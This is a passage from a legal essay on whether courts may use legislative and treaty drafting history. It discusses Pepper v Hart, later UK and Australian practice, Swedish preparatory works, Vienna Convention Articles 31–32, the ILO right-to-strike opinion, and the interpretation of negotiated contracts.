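His constitutional objection is more serious. It resembles Manning's objection to committee reports, except that here the government could settle the law by making a speech. If Sheldon had said that teachers would pay tax on the average cost, they would have lost on the reasoning in *Pepper*, although courts traditionally resolve doubts about a tax in the taxpayer's favour. The government denied that the decision had gone so far. According to Hansard, the Lord Advocate, Lord Rodger, told peers that the law was still in the text of the statute, and that courts could use ministers' statements only "as an aid". But a statement that meets all three conditions is clear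 on the point in dispute, and a judge who has just called the text ambiguous will find it hard to rule the other way.

Steyn also expected ministers to start speaking with the courts in mind, and there is some evidence that they did. In 1997 the Lord Chancellor, answering a question about the human rights bill, said that "one always has in mind" *Pepper v Hart* when answering such questions. In a written answer the same year (Hansard, 1997), the minister Roger Freeman said that departmental lawyers generally checked speeches for how they might affect interpretation. Such checks probably make ministers' statements more accurate, and Freeman presented them as a way to avoid errors. They also let the government put its preferred reading on the record without having to defend it as an amendment.

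Steyn would instead treat *Pepper* as a rule about fairness. The government assured Parliament that it did not intend to impose a tax, got its bill through, and then tried to collect the tax. A court can stop the government from collecting it without deciding what Parliament intended. On this reading, a court may admit a minister's categorical assurance *against* the government but not in its favour. Steyn still allows judges to read *Hansard* to learn what problem a statute addressed.

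In the park example, suppose the town's parks department proposes the ban on vehicles and promises the councillors that cyclists can carry on as before. If the department later fines a cyclist, he can hold it to that promise. But if the department had told the councillors that the ban covered prams, a parent could still argue that a pram is not a vehicle, and the department could not cite its own speech in reply. This removes most of the reason for the department to plant self-serving statements in the record, because it could not rely on them in court.

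In *A retreat from Pepper v Hart*, Vogenauer (2005) set out to refute the reasons for narrowing that decision. He argued that the courts should reverse their retreat from it, and that Steyn's alternative creates its own conceptual and practical difficulties.

One difficulty is that many statutes apply to private parties as well as the government, so the same words would in effect have two meanings. If a minister assures Parliament that an employment law covers part-time staff, a part-time civil servant could rely on the assurance, but a part-time shop assistant with the same contract could not, because the shop never promised anything.

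It is also unclear whom the government treated unfairly in *Pepper*. Nobody suggested that the teachers had sent their sons to Malvern because of what Sheldon told a committee. The people who relied on his answer were the members who withdrew their amendments. If their reliance is the reason for holding the government to that answer, Steyn has to accept that Parliament passed the section on a certain understanding, which is close to the parliamentary intention he calls a phantom. Sheldon's government had also lost office by the time the Revenue taxed these teachers, and it is debatable how far one government's policy promise should bind the next.

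A defender of Steyn could answer that the assurance leaves the statute's meaning unchanged and only limits what the government may fairly do, much as a public body may have to follow a policy it has announced. This avoids the problem of two meanings but gives citizens less protection, because a public body can often change its policy if it gives notice and has good reasons, whereas it cannot change what a statute means.

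### How British courts narrowed the exception

The courts have not adopted Steyn's version outright. They have mostly narrowed *Pepper* by applying its conditions strictly.

*Spath Holme* (2000), which the property magazine Estates Gazette reported as *R v Secretary of State for the Environment, Transport and the Regions*, was a challenge to a cap on rent increases. Ministers had imposed the cap under a 1985 statute that let them restrict rents, after some tenants with regulated rents suffered sharp increases. A landlord with twelve flats argued that Parliament had not given ministers the power for this purpose, and the Court of Appeal agreed. According to Estates Gazette, the court had consulted parliamentary reports on an earlier version of the power and traced the power's purpose to the Counter-Inflation Act 1973.

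The House of Lords restored the cap. Lord Bingham accepted that the wording of the power was very broad, but he did not find it ambiguous, and a court can consult *Hansard* only when the wording is ambiguous. He added that a minister who describes how the government expects to use a power is seldom trying to define its legal limits. Only a categorical assurance that ministers would not use the power in a particular situation could help the landlord. This exception is close to what Steyn wanted, though Lord Bingham confined it to disputes about the scope of a power.

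In *Wilson v First County Trust* (2003), a pawnbroker had lent a woman £5,000 against her car. The agreement misstated the amount of the loan, so the Consumer Credit Act 1974 made the agreement unenforceable. The Court of Appeal thought this rule might breach the pawnbroker's human rights. It searched the debates for Parliament's reasons, found no adequate explanation, and declared the provision incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The House of Lords overturned the declaration. It allowed judges to use *Hansard* for background, such as the social problem a statute was meant to address, but not to treat a law as less justified because members had debated it badly. Lord Nicholls also warned courts not to give a minister's statement decisive weight, or to assume that members agreed with it.

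The current leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *R (O) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2022). O, a girl born in Britain in 2007, had a right to register as a citizen once she was ten. The fee was £973, but her mother could raise only £386, enough to cover the cost of processing the application. O's lawyers argued that the government had no power to set a fee that made her right worthless, and quoted a minister's explanation of the citizenship provision to a Commons committee. The government quoted a minister on the 2014 Act that authorised the fees.

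The Court refused to use either statement because neither side had shown that a provision was ambiguous. It also found the statements that O cited too unclear, and it ruled against her. The Court did not draw Steyn's distinction, under which O's lawyers could have tried to hold the Home Office to what its minister had said, but the government could not have relied on its own minister's words.

Lord Hodge, who gave the main judgment, repeated Lord Nicholls's view from *Spath Holme* that the "intention of Parliament" is objective. It is the intention a court reasonably attributes to Parliament based on the words Parliament used, not what a minister, the drafter or even most members had in mind. This is close to the American textualists' position, and it is hard to reconcile with *Pepper*, where Lord Browne-Wilkinson asked whether Parliament had actually relied on Sheldon's answers.

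Judges may consult other documents more freely than *Hansard*. They may read White Papers (government policy papers), Law Commission reports and the explanatory notes to an Act even when the text looks clear, and may discover from them that it is ambiguous. Lady Arden, who agreed with Lord Hodge, went a little further, writing that such material can sometimes influence what a provision means. She did not include *Hansard* because special rules govern it.

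The distinction is somewhat artificial, since the government also writes White Papers and explanatory notes. A White Paper mainly describes a problem and a policy, but explanatory notes deal with particular provisions, as Sheldon did. The better justification is that officials write the notes in advance and anyone can read them free alongside the Act, whereas a minister in committee may have to improvise an answer to an unexpected question.

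The Supreme Court has kept to this approach. It cited *R (O)* in *News Corp v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* (2023), in a passage that the barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row quote in *Statutory Interpretation (Collatory Case)*. It cited *R (O)* again in *For Women Scotland v Scottish Ministers* (2025), where it held that "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 means biological sex.

### Australia's statutory rule

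Australia's Parliament settled the question by legislation in 1984, when it added section 15AB to the Acts Interpretation Act 1901. The section allows courts to consult outside material if a provision is ambiguous or obscure, or if its ordinary meaning would be absurd or unreasonable. As Steyn notes, *Pepper* was a parallel development. But the Australian rule is wider, because it also lets courts use the material to confirm the ordinary meaning of a provision that seems clear, and to look beyond ministers' statements to law-reform reports, treaties, explanatory memoranda and the rest of the parliamentary record.

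The teachers' lawyers in *Pepper* had asked for a rule much like this, including the power to confirm a clear meaning. Their proposal made Lord Mackay fear that lawyers would have to search *Hansard* in practically every case. To deal with this problem, the Australian section requires judges to consider two needs before they use the material or decide its weight: people's need to rely on the ordinary meaning of the text, and the need to avoid prolonging a case for no good reason.

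Wide access to parliamentary records has not made ministers' statements decisive. In *Re Bolton; Ex parte Beane* (1987), the Australian authorities had used a statute on visiting forces to arrest an American deserter living in the country. The minister who introduced the bill had told Parliament plainly that it applied to deserters whether or not they belonged to a visiting force. The High Court of Australia gave his speech serious consideration but ordered the man's release, because the enacted words did not cover deserters from outside a visiting force. It held that a court must not substitute a minister's words for the text of the law, especially when liberty is at stake. The case suggests that a court can control the influence of these records through the weight it gives them, without making them hard to admit.

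### Sweden's preparatory works

Swedish courts give preparatory works much greater weight. Judges, officials and lawyers routinely look in them for the answer when a provision is unclear, although the documents are not binding. Swedish statutes can be fairly short because the preparatory works supply much of the detail.

The process behind a major law is long and mostly public. The government usually appoints a commission of inquiry, which publishes a report with draft provisions and the reasons for them. The government sends this report to public agencies, courts, universities and interest groups for written comments. Senior judges on the Council on Legislation review many of the drafts. The government then presents a bill to parliament, with a summary of the comments and a commentary on each section. A parliamentary committee studies the bill and writes its own report, in which it can correct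 the commentary before the chamber votes.

The commentary therefore has many of the features that make a record reliable. People who know the subject write it in advance, about the wording that parliament will vote on, and members receive it together with the text. An official who wanted to plant a misleading sentence would usually have to get it past the agencies and interest groups that it would harm. Swedish governments also often lack a majority, so the parties whose votes they need have a reason to read the commentary closely.

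Australia has some of the same advantages. Its ministers normally present each bill with an explanatory memorandum that goes through the provisions one by one. In all three countries, the government drafts most of the bills that pass and can usually prevent changes it dislikes. Its explanation is therefore more likely to match the final text than an American committee's report on a bill that both chambers may go on to rewrite. But this control also strengthens Steyn's objection, because a judge who follows the government's explanation may be following the government's wishes on a point that parliament never considered.

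Swedish practice also allows a government to leave part of a rule out of the statute. A European directive on unfair consumer contracts came with a list of terms that may be unfair. Sweden printed the list in its preparatory works but not in the statute, and the European Commission sued. In *Commission v Sweden* (2002), the European Court of Justice found for Sweden, partly because preparatory works are an established aid to interpretation in the Nordic countries and consumers could consult them. But the list was only illustrative, so leaving it out of the statute took away no rights. If a government put a binding prohibition in the commentary, careful drafting and wide consultation would not answer the objection that parliament had never enacted it.

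## How does the drafting history of a treaty affect its meaning?

International law, like Australia, has a written rule about when courts may consult drafting records, found in Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The Convention binds only the states that join it. But the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, regards the two articles as customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined. The Court therefore applies them to older treaties and to states outside the Convention.

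### The two articles

Under the general rule in Article 31, a court must read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context is limited to the treaty's whole text, including the preamble and annexes, and any side agreements or documents that the parties accepted when they concluded the treaty. The court must also take account of any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, later practice that shows they agree about its meaning, and other rules of international law that apply between them. If the parties intended a term to have a special meaning, the court must give it that meaning.

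Article 32 allows a court to use supplementary means of interpretation, including the preparatory works and the circumstances in which the states concluded the treaty. A court may use them to confirm the meaning it has reached under Article 31. It may use them to determine the meaning only if Article 31 has left the meaning ambiguous or obscure, or has led to a result that is "manifestly absurd or unreasonable".

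Suppose a treaty between two countries bans "vehicles" from a park on their shared border, and a warden stops a cyclist. A court would start with the word "vehicles" and read it alongside the rest of the treaty. The preamble might mention the safety of walkers, which counts against the cyclist, while an annex might list places for bicycle racks, which helps him. If wardens from both countries have let cyclists in for ten years and neither government has objected, the court must consider that too. It would use the minutes of the negotiations to settle the question only if the meaning were still in doubt. If the court had already concluded that bicycles may enter, it could still cite the minutes as confirmation.

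The wardens' practice therefore ranks above the minutes, although it came later. American courts give the least weight to statements made after the vote, such as the one in the vaccine case, where a single committee was explaining a decision that the whole Congress had made. Under Article 31, later agreement or practice counts only if it shows a common understanding among the parties, who could amend the treaty themselves. The closer American parallel is a later statute that declares what an earlier one meant.

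The International Law Commission, the UN expert body that drafted the articles, ranked preparatory works lower for a similar reason. *Article 32 Supplementary means of interpretation* (Le Bouthillier, 2011) explains that the Commission thought everything in Article 31 relates to the parties' agreement at or after the time they expressed it in the text. Preparatory works predate that agreement. One member, Herbert Briggs, objected that later practice and other rules of international law are not part of the text either, so he saw no reason to rank the drafting history below them. Roberto Ago answered that the drafting history shows only how the parties arrived at the text.

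### How strict is the order?

Many international lawyers treat the two articles as a fixed sequence. *The Travaux of Travaux* (Mortenson, 2013) collects examples. Georges Abi-Saab, who once headed the World Trade Organization's appeals body, described a "rigid sequence" in which the court must exhaust each step before moving to the next. Ulf Linderfalk, a Swedish scholar of treaty interpretation, wrote in 2007 that supplementary means are for cases where the primary means "have proved insufficient". A law professor in Vienna reportedly failed students who answered that the parties' intention mattered.

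Older judgments seem to support this view. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice, predecessor of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), wrote that there was no occasion to consult preparatory works if the text was clear enough. In 1950 the ICJ called it "not permissible" to consult them when the words had a natural meaning that it could apply. More recently it has tended to call consulting them in such cases unnecessary. But the judges in *Lotus* did look at the preparatory works, as the United States later pointed out.

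Mortenson argues that the strict view misunderstands what governments agreed in 1969. He concludes from the minutes, drafts and internal papers of the bodies that worked on the Convention that the drafters expected a court to examine preparatory works in any seriously contested case. The court would form a provisional view of the text under Article 31, test it against the drafting history, and return to the text if necessary. A few delegates tried to limit the use of preparatory works to cases where the text was ambiguous or absurd, but the others rejected each attempt. The drafters also knew the usual objections, including the risk that negotiators would insert self-serving statements and that some states would have better access to the records than others.

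The main evidence against Mortenson is the defeat of a United States proposal to merge the two articles into a single list, from which a court could use whatever was helpful. According to Le Bouthillier, 70 states voted against it, 8 voted for it and 10 abstained. Mortenson replies that the opponents associated the proposal with Myres McDougal, a Yale law professor in the American delegation, and feared it would let judges replace a treaty's meaning with whatever they thought was good policy. In his view, they were not objecting to drafting history.

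This explanation is plausible, but it has the same weakness as inferences from proposals that Congress rejects. Seventy governments can vote against the same amendment for different reasons. Some may have worried about McDougal, while others may have wanted the text to come first. The failed attempts to restrict preparatory works are better evidence for Mortenson, because they concerned the disputed point directly. Even so, the delegates adopted an article that sets special conditions for using preparatory works to determine a meaning. Those conditions would be odd if the delegates wanted courts to weigh the records freely in every case.

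Linderfalk answered him in a 2014 working paper, *Is the Vienna Convention Hostile to Drafting History*, which describes Mortenson's assumptions as either fundamentally flawed or seriously debatable. One assumption open to question is that the Convention's own drafting history should control how we read it. A defender of the strict view could say that Articles 31 and 32 are clear, so the records cannot change their meaning. Mortenson anticipates this objection and points out that even the strictest reading allows preparatory works to resolve an ambiguity, and he thinks other scholars have shown that the articles are at least ambiguous. He also concedes that courts' practice since 1969 might have changed the rule, though he doubts that it has.

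The International Court of Justice now takes a position somewhere between the two. Its *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) describes the elements of Article 31 as "a single combined operation", citing the Court's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025). So a judge need not exhaust the ordinary meaning before considering the treaty's purpose. But the Court still finished with Article 31 before it turned to the preparatory works, and presented them as a check on a conclusion it had already reached.

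### Confirming a meaning or correcting it

Article 32 does not cover the situation in which a court finds the text clear and reasonable, looks at the preparatory works for confirmation, and discovers that the negotiators meant something else. Stephen Schwebel, a judge of the International Court of Justice and later its president, argues in *May Preparatory Work be Used to Correct Rather than Confirm* (1996) that the court may then correct its reading.

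His first argument is that judges have nearly always read the preparatory works by the time they decide whether the text is clear, because the parties put those works before the court at the start. Shabtai Rosenne, a member of the International Law Commission, had made this point in 1964. He thought it "close to a legal fiction" for a court to claim that it used the preparatory works only to confirm an opinion it had already formed. His colleague Mustafa Yasseen added that a text may only appear clear, and that one sometimes has to consult the preparatory works to find out.

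Schwebel then argues that the word "confirm" in Article 32 would add almost nothing if a court could cite the preparatory works when they agreed with its reading but had to ignore them when they didn't. A reading that is already clear does not need confirmation, and lawyers generally presume that every clause in a treaty has some use. He also quotes the Portuguese delegate at the Vienna conference, who asked what should happen if the preparatory works contradicted a text that seemed clear, and answered that good faith required a court to take them into consideration. Schwebel knew of nothing in the conference records that contradicted this answer, though he admits that the delegates said surprisingly little about the problem.

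The argument about pointless words is the weaker of the two. Confirmation can be useful even if it never changes the result, because it shows the losing state that the judges looked at its evidence and may make the judges more confident. "Confirm" also does not normally mean "correct". The silence of more than a hundred delegations after one speech is weak evidence that they agreed with it, for the same reasons that silence in a legislature is hard to interpret.

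Yasseen's point is harder to answer. A judge who finds that both sides understood a phrase in an unexpected way can reread the text, notice that the phrase could bear that meaning, and call it ambiguous. Article 32 then allows the judge to use the preparatory works to determine the meaning, without having to correct a clear text. The disagreement therefore matters mainly when the words cannot bear the meaning the negotiators had in mind, such as when a typist has left out "not".

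A rule that allows drafting history only to confirm a reading also has a practical problem. Kenneth Vandevelde, whom Mortenson quotes, described how it probably works. If the history supports a court's first impression, the court calls the text clear and cites the history as confirmation. If the history points the other way, the court can set it aside on the ground that the text is clear. This resembles the complaint that judges pick out the parts of the record that support them, except that here the rule itself seems to permit it.

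### Qatar v. Bahrain

Schwebel had just dissented in a case about how drafting history affects a treaty's meaning. Qatar and Bahrain disagreed about several islands and shoals and about their maritime boundary, and the King of Saudi Arabia had been mediating for years. In December 1990 the two countries' foreign ministers signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha, which gave the king until May 1991 to find a solution. After that, "the two parties" could submit the matter to the International Court of Justice. The king did not find a solution, and in July 1991 Qatar applied to the Court by itself.

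The Court can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. Qatar argued that Bahrain had consented in the minutes, since either state could now apply alone. Bahrain argued that they had to apply together. The Arabic original used *al-tarafan*, a grammatical form for exactly two people or things. That form by itself doesn't settle whether the two must act jointly, just as "The two residents may use the garage" doesn't settle whether they must use it together.

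The drafts seemed to favour Bahrain. An earlier version allowed "either of the two parties" to go to the Court, which was what Qatar wanted. Bahrain asked for a change, and the ministers signed a text with "the two parties" instead.

In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1995), the International Court of Justice ruled for Qatar by ten votes to five. The majority relied mainly on the text and its purpose. The two states had always been able to apply jointly, and their attempts to agree on a joint application had failed. A provision that only repeated this option would have achieved nothing, whereas the May 1991 deadline made sense if either state could then apply alone. The majority also looked at the drafts and found them inconclusive. The ministers had dropped wording that matched Qatar's interpretation, but they had not adopted wording that matched Bahrain's, such as a requirement to apply jointly. The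 majority did not see why dropping Qatar's wording should imply that the ministers had accepted Bahrain's interpretation.

Schwebel dissented. He thought the change showed that Bahrain had refused to let Qatar apply alone, so the two states never had a common intention to allow it. In his view, the majority set this evidence aside because it did not confirm the meaning they had found in the text. Mortenson lists the judgment among those in which the strict view of Article 32 may have led a court to favour a strained reading over what the parties intended.

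The dissent seems more persuasive. The drafts have many of the features that make a record reliable: they date from before the signing, both governments knew about them, and the change was to the disputed words. They also come from a negotiation between two states, so there is no need to find one intention among hundreds of legislators. The majority was right that rejecting one wording does not mean adopting its opposite, and the ministers may have chosen a vague phrase because they could not agree. But if they could not agree, it is hard to see how Bahrain had consented. The majority's best argument is the one from purpose, although a state may sign a provision that achieves little because it doesn't want to be bound to more.

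The Court had better reason to refuse to rely on what Bahrain's foreign minister said after signing. At an earlier stage of the case, he declared that he had never meant to sign a binding agreement. The Court held in 1994 that his intentions did not matter, because he had signed a text that recorded commitments his government had accepted. In 1990, Qatar could read the drafts and the minutes but could not know what the minister privately intended.

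### Which records count

The Vienna Convention does not define preparatory works because the International Law Commission worried that a definition would exclude useful evidence. Drafts, conference minutes and letters between negotiators clearly count. Courts disagree about papers that only one side saw.

An arbitration tribunal took a strict view of what counts as preparatory work in the *Young Loan* case (1980), about a German international loan from before the war. It held that the material must normally be in writing, and that all the parties must have had access to it and known about it. Minutes of a meeting that excluded some states could not show what those states had agreed to unless they were familiar with the minutes by the time they signed. Other judges have been less strict. In a 1910 dispute about fishing rights, the Argentinian arbitrator Luis María Drago relied on one negotiator's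 private journal. In a case between Nicaragua and Honduras, the International Court of Justice used a report by the United States about its own delegation to a conference.

The *Young Loan* approach is better in principle. A government's private notes can show what it hoped a clause would mean, but the other side cannot object to a note it has never seen. Such notes may still help with narrower questions, such as whether a word had a technical meaning at the time. Esmé Shirlow and Michael Waibel, two scholars of international law, suggest that courts should ask how much a document shows about the parties' joint intention, rather than whether it counts as preparatory work. A court could then read a private journal without giving it the same weight as agreed minutes, but there would be no obvious limit on how much it should read.

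After signing a treaty, a government often has to explain it to parliament before it can ratify. In a boundary dispute between Guinea and Guinea-Bissau, a tribunal held in 1985 that such explanations are not preparatory works but considered them anyway as another supplementary means of interpretation. The government may want to make the treaty sound harmless to legislators, which makes its explanation less reliable. An admission that the treaty restricts its freedom is more credible because it goes against the government's interest.

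Negotiators can avoid much of the uncertainty about what a provision means by agreeing on an explanation of it. The states that drafted the UN convention against organised crime recorded interpretative notes on some of its provisions, and the International Court of Justice took account of one of them in a case between Equatorial Guinea and France. Such a note is much better evidence than one delegate's speech, because all the negotiating states approved it.

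A delegate's statement is a less reliable guide to a treaty's meaning when the other delegates merely did not object to it. At the conference on the Refugee Convention in 1951, the Dutch delegate asked to place on record that the ban on returning refugees to danger did not cover mass migrations. Nobody objected, and the president of the conference had the statement recorded. In *Sale v. Haitian Centers Council* (1993), the United States Supreme Court used it to support its conclusion that American ships could intercept Haitians at sea and send them home. The other delegates' silence shows at most that they accepted the point about mass migrations, and a sudden mass movement across a land border is a different problem from a policy of stopping boats on the high seas. Other parts of the record may also support the opposite reading.

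### States that took no part in the drafting

The strict view about access creates a difficulty for large treaties, since many of the states they bind joined later. The Permanent Court faced this in the *River Oder* case (1929). Under the Treaty of Versailles, an international commission supervised shipping on the Oder, and Poland disagreed with six other countries about whether the commission's powers extended to stretches of two tributaries inside Poland. The other countries wanted to use the records of the 1919 peace conference, but Poland objected. The Court excluded the records because three of the states in the case, including Germany, had taken no part in preparing the treaty, so the records could not determine its meaning for those states. The Court then decided against Poland without using the records.

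This rule is fair to a state that had no chance to speak or read the minutes. But if we applied it to every treaty, the same words could mean one thing between two founding members and another for a state that joined later. Lord Steyn's version of *Pepper v Hart* has a similar problem, because a statute could bind the government in one way and a private employer in another. The rule would also make the records useless in many disputes about general treaties. Kiribati, for example, ratified the International Labour Organization's Convention No. 87 in 2000, but negotiators had finished it in 1948, when Kiribati was still a British colony.

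The International Law Commission doubted the *River Oder* rule when it drafted the Vienna Convention, and did not include it in Article 32. It observed that a state thinking of joining a treaty can ask to see the preparatory works first. This argument works reasonably well for published conference records but badly for unpublished ones, and it gives a state no reason to accept a secret understanding between the original negotiators. The test should therefore be whether the state could have found the records before it joined, not whether it took part in the negotiations.

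### The right to strike

Convention No. 87 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments share power with employers and unions, protects the freedom of workers and employers to form organisations. The text does not mention strikes, but the ILO's supervisory committees gradually came to hold that it protects the right to strike. Employers' representatives contested this from 1989, and in 2023 the ILO asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on the question.

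Among the opponents, Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland argued that the drafting history confirmed that the drafters had left strikes out on purpose, according to CEBRI, a Brazilian foreign-policy think tank. Some participants also wanted the International Court of Justice to give the records more weight than usual. They pointed out that the Vienna Convention allows for an international organisation's own rules, and argued that the ILO had a practice of relying on preparatory works because they record joint deliberations by employers, workers and governments. The Court was not persuaded that this practice amounted to a rule, so it applied Article 32 in the ordinary way.

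Under Article 31, the Court started with the right of workers' organisations "to organise their administration and activities and to formulate their programmes". A strike is an activity, and one of the main ways unions pursue the interests the Convention exists to protect. The Court found no later practice that showed agreement among the parties, because several states had opposed the committees' view. It found more support in two UN human rights treaties that nearly all the parties had also joined. It concluded that the Convention protects the right to strike, and that this meaning was neither ambiguous nor unreasonable. It turned to the drafting history only after reaching this conclusion, to see whether the history confirmed it.

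The records contain the following sequence:

- In 1947 the American Federation of Labor proposed asking how far countries recognised and protected the right to strike. The ILO's secretariat, the International Labour Office, noted that this related directly to freedom of association. The UN resolution that passed the subject to the ILO did not mention strikes.
- The Office then asked governments a narrower question: should the Convention make clear that letting public officials join unions did not prejudge whether they could strike? Most agreed. A few went further, and the Netherlands wrote that the Convention should not deal with the right to strike at all.
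- Summing up the replies in 1948, the Office wrote that several governments had emphasised, justifiably in its view, that the Convention "relates only to the freedom of association and not to the right to strike". It added that the conference would consider strikes under a separate item, on conciliation and arbitration, and it left the proposed clause out.

The International Court of Justice called this "inconclusive". It reasoned that most governments had answered only the question about public officials, and that very few had mentioned the right to strike in general. The drafters had therefore left the general question open. On 21 May 2026 the Court advised, by ten votes to four, that the Convention protects the right to strike, but did not define the right's content or limits.

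The judges disagreed about the drafting records, as law professor Julia Emtseva describes in Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike* (2026). Judge Peter Tomka, dissenting, thought the records left little doubt that nobody had intended to include a right to strike, and he accused the majority of "cherry-picking". Vice-President Julia Sebutinde agreed with the result but thought the text was so clear that the Court did not need to consult the records. According to UN News (2026), Judge Xue Hanqin called the opinion "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation" and wanted the Court to focus on the text and its drafting history.

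The Office's summary is the strongest evidence for Tomka's view, but it came from the Convention's drafters rather than the conference that adopted it. The drafters attributed to several governments a broader view than most of them had expressed, and the Court was right to go back to the replies. The summary is still hard to dismiss, because governments received it before the conference adopted the Convention and could have objected if they thought the Convention covered strikes. The records are therefore fairly good evidence that the people involved did not think they were creating a right to strike in 1948. They are much weaker evidence that anyone meant to prevent the words "activities" and "programmes" from covering strikes later. Leaving the question open is different from answering no, and whether that difference should help the workers or the employers depends on one's theory of interpretation.

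The opinion also changes what Article 32 is for. Because the article uses the word "including", the Court held that its list of supplementary means is open. It relied on three further kinds: the practice of a majority of the parties, the views of the ILO's supervisory committees, to which it gave "great weight", and regional human rights treaties. It found that all three confirmed its conclusion. The majority's practice had not qualified under Article 31 because some states disagreed, but the Court accepted it as confirmation under Article 32. Nearly all the evidence the Court treated as confirming dates from after 1948. The Court found the only supplementary evidence from the drafting itself inconclusive.

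Emtseva sees some value in the Court's approach because it openly examined the employers' best evidence. But she worries that it gives other courts a template for reaching a result under Article 31 first and then declaring any awkward drafting history inconclusive. The Court had done much the same in *Qatar v. Bahrain*, where the contrary evidence was stronger. A court that follows this method can still be right about the treaty, as the Court may well have been about strikes. The method would be easier to trust if judges explained what a drafting record would have to contain to change their interpretation.

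## Whose intention counts when one party writes the rule or promise?

The states that negotiated Convention No. 87 wanted different things, so a court could doubt whether they shared any intention about strikes. A court has much less reason for that doubt when one party writes a text alone. But if the text binds that party, the party has a reason to claim later that it meant something narrower.

Suppose a company owns the park and, to win over the neighbours, gives them a leaflet promising that "no vehicles will use the park after dark". A month later, its maintenance truck drives through at midnight. The company replies that it meant visitors' cars, and produces a memo, written before the leaflet, that proves it. The town clerk's memo was doubtful evidence because the councillors might not have shared his view. The company's memo is excellent evidence of what the company meant, since the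 company both drafted and adopted the promise. However, the neighbours never saw the memo. If a court followed it, any company could make a broad promise in public and use a private document to narrow it later.

### Negotiated contracts

When two businesses negotiate a contract, both write it and both are bound by it. English courts nevertheless refuse to use the negotiations to interpret it. The leading modern case is the House of Lords' *Chartbrook Ltd v Persimmon Homes Ltd & Ors* (2009), about a housing development in London. Persimmon, a house-builder, agreed to build flats on Chartbrook's land and to pay a minimum land price for each flat, plus an additional payment. The contract defined the additional payment as 23.4% of the price achieved for the flat "in excess of" the minimum, less certain costs.

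The minimum for a flat of 700 square feet was £53,438. If the flat sold for £250,000, and ignoring costs, Chartbrook would subtract the minimum first and claim 23.4% of the remaining £196,562, which is about £46,000. Persimmon would take 23.4% of the whole price, or £58,500, and then subtract the minimum, leaving about £5,000. Over the whole development, the additional payment was about £4.5 million under Chartbrook's method and about £0.9 million under Persimmon's.

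The grammar favoured Chartbrook, which won in both lower courts, but the House of Lords ruled for Persimmon. Lord Hoffmann pointed out that an "additional" payment on top of a "minimum guaranteed" one ought to depend on something uncertain. Yet both sides had expected such a flat to sell for about £200,000, so on Chartbrook's reading the additional payment was almost certain to be owed. He concluded that a reasonable reader who knew the background would see that something had gone wrong with the wording.

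That settled the case without evidence of the negotiations, but Persimmon had also asked the judges to abandon the rule that excludes such evidence. Lord Wilberforce had defended the rule in 1971 because he thought the evidence was unhelpful, since each side's position shifts from letter to letter and only the final document records what they agreed. Sometimes the parties settle on wording that each side understands differently, hoping no dispute will arise. Critics replied that the letters occasionally contain a real agreement on the disputed point. Lord Hoffmann accepted this, and admitted that the rule may sometimes hold parties to terms that a reasonable observer of the negotiations would not think they had intended.

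He kept the rule anyway, mainly for practical reasons. Without it, lawyers would have to read all the correspondence and take statements from the negotiators, and businesses might start writing letters for the benefit of a future judge. He thought *Pepper v Hart* had already had both effects on arguments about statutes. Lady Hale was more tempted by Persimmon's invitation. The law firm Travers Smith quotes her as writing that the negotiations had made the matter "crystal clear".

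Her remark exposes a weakness in the argument about cost. She had read the letters because the rule does not exclude them for every purpose. A party can still use them to seek rectification, the correction of a written contract that fails to record what the parties agreed. Lawyers therefore often do the research anyway, and the judge must then ignore it when interpreting the contract.

The United Nations sales convention of 1980, which governs many cross-border sales of goods between businesses, takes the opposite approach to negotiations. Under Article 8, a court first asks what a party intended by its words, but that intention counts only if the other party knew of it or "could not have been unaware" of it. Otherwise the court asks what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood. At both steps it must consider all relevant circumstances, including the negotiations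 and what the parties did afterwards.

An American appeals court applied Article 8 in *MCC-Marble v. Ceramica Nuova d'Agostino* (1998). The president of a Florida tile company had signed an Italian manufacturer's order form, although he could not read the Italian terms on the back. The company offered sworn statements, some from the manufacturer's representatives, that neither side had meant those terms to apply. Ordinary American contract law would probably have excluded this evidence, but the appeals court held that Article 8 required the trial court to consider it.

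Lord Hoffmann attributed the convention's openness to a French philosophy of contract, which treats the parties' intentions as a question of psychological fact. That seems only partly right, because the second step of Article 8 is close to the English test. The convention would not help the park company either. The company could cite anything it told the neighbours before they relied on the leaflet, but its memo records an intention they had no means of knowing.

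English courts restrict the evidence further when a document is addressed to people who were not there when it was made. In *Bratton Seymour v Oxborough* (1992), the Court of Appeal interpreted the articles of association of a company that managed a block of flats. It ignored background facts that every original signatory would have known, because anyone may consult the register of companies and rely on the articles. In *The Starsin* (2004), the House of Lords identified the carrier from the front of a shipping document and disregarded the back, because the bankers who handle such documents could not be expected to read the small print.

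### Contra proferentem

Investors usually join a fund on terms that its managers have written. *SI Management LP v. Wininger*, decided by the Supreme Court of Delaware in 1998, concerned a partnership that had about 1,850 investors and owned shares in a manufacturer of synthetic fabric. The general partner, which ran the partnership, proposed letting the investors cash out or take shares directly, which required changes to the partnership agreement. Under that agreement, the investors' voting rights took effect only after a lawyer chosen by some of them had approved the legality of what they were voting on.

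The general partner argued that this safeguard applied only to changes the investors had initiated, citing a passage from the memorandum it had sent to prospective investors. The court found the agreement ambiguous at best and refused to rely on the memorandum. It applied contra proferentem, the rule that courts read an unclear term against the party that wrote it, and left in place a temporary order blocking the plan.

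The court reasoned that outside evidence helps to interpret a contract only if it can show what *all* the parties intended. When two businesses have negotiated a clause, their drafts may show what both understood. The Delaware court had allowed such evidence in *Eagle Industries v. DeVilbiss* (1997), where companies with equal bargaining power had negotiated the disputed clause. The investors in *SI Management* apparently did not help write the contract and could only accept or reject it. The court told the trial judge to check this before issuing a final order, since evidence of real negotiations could change the result.

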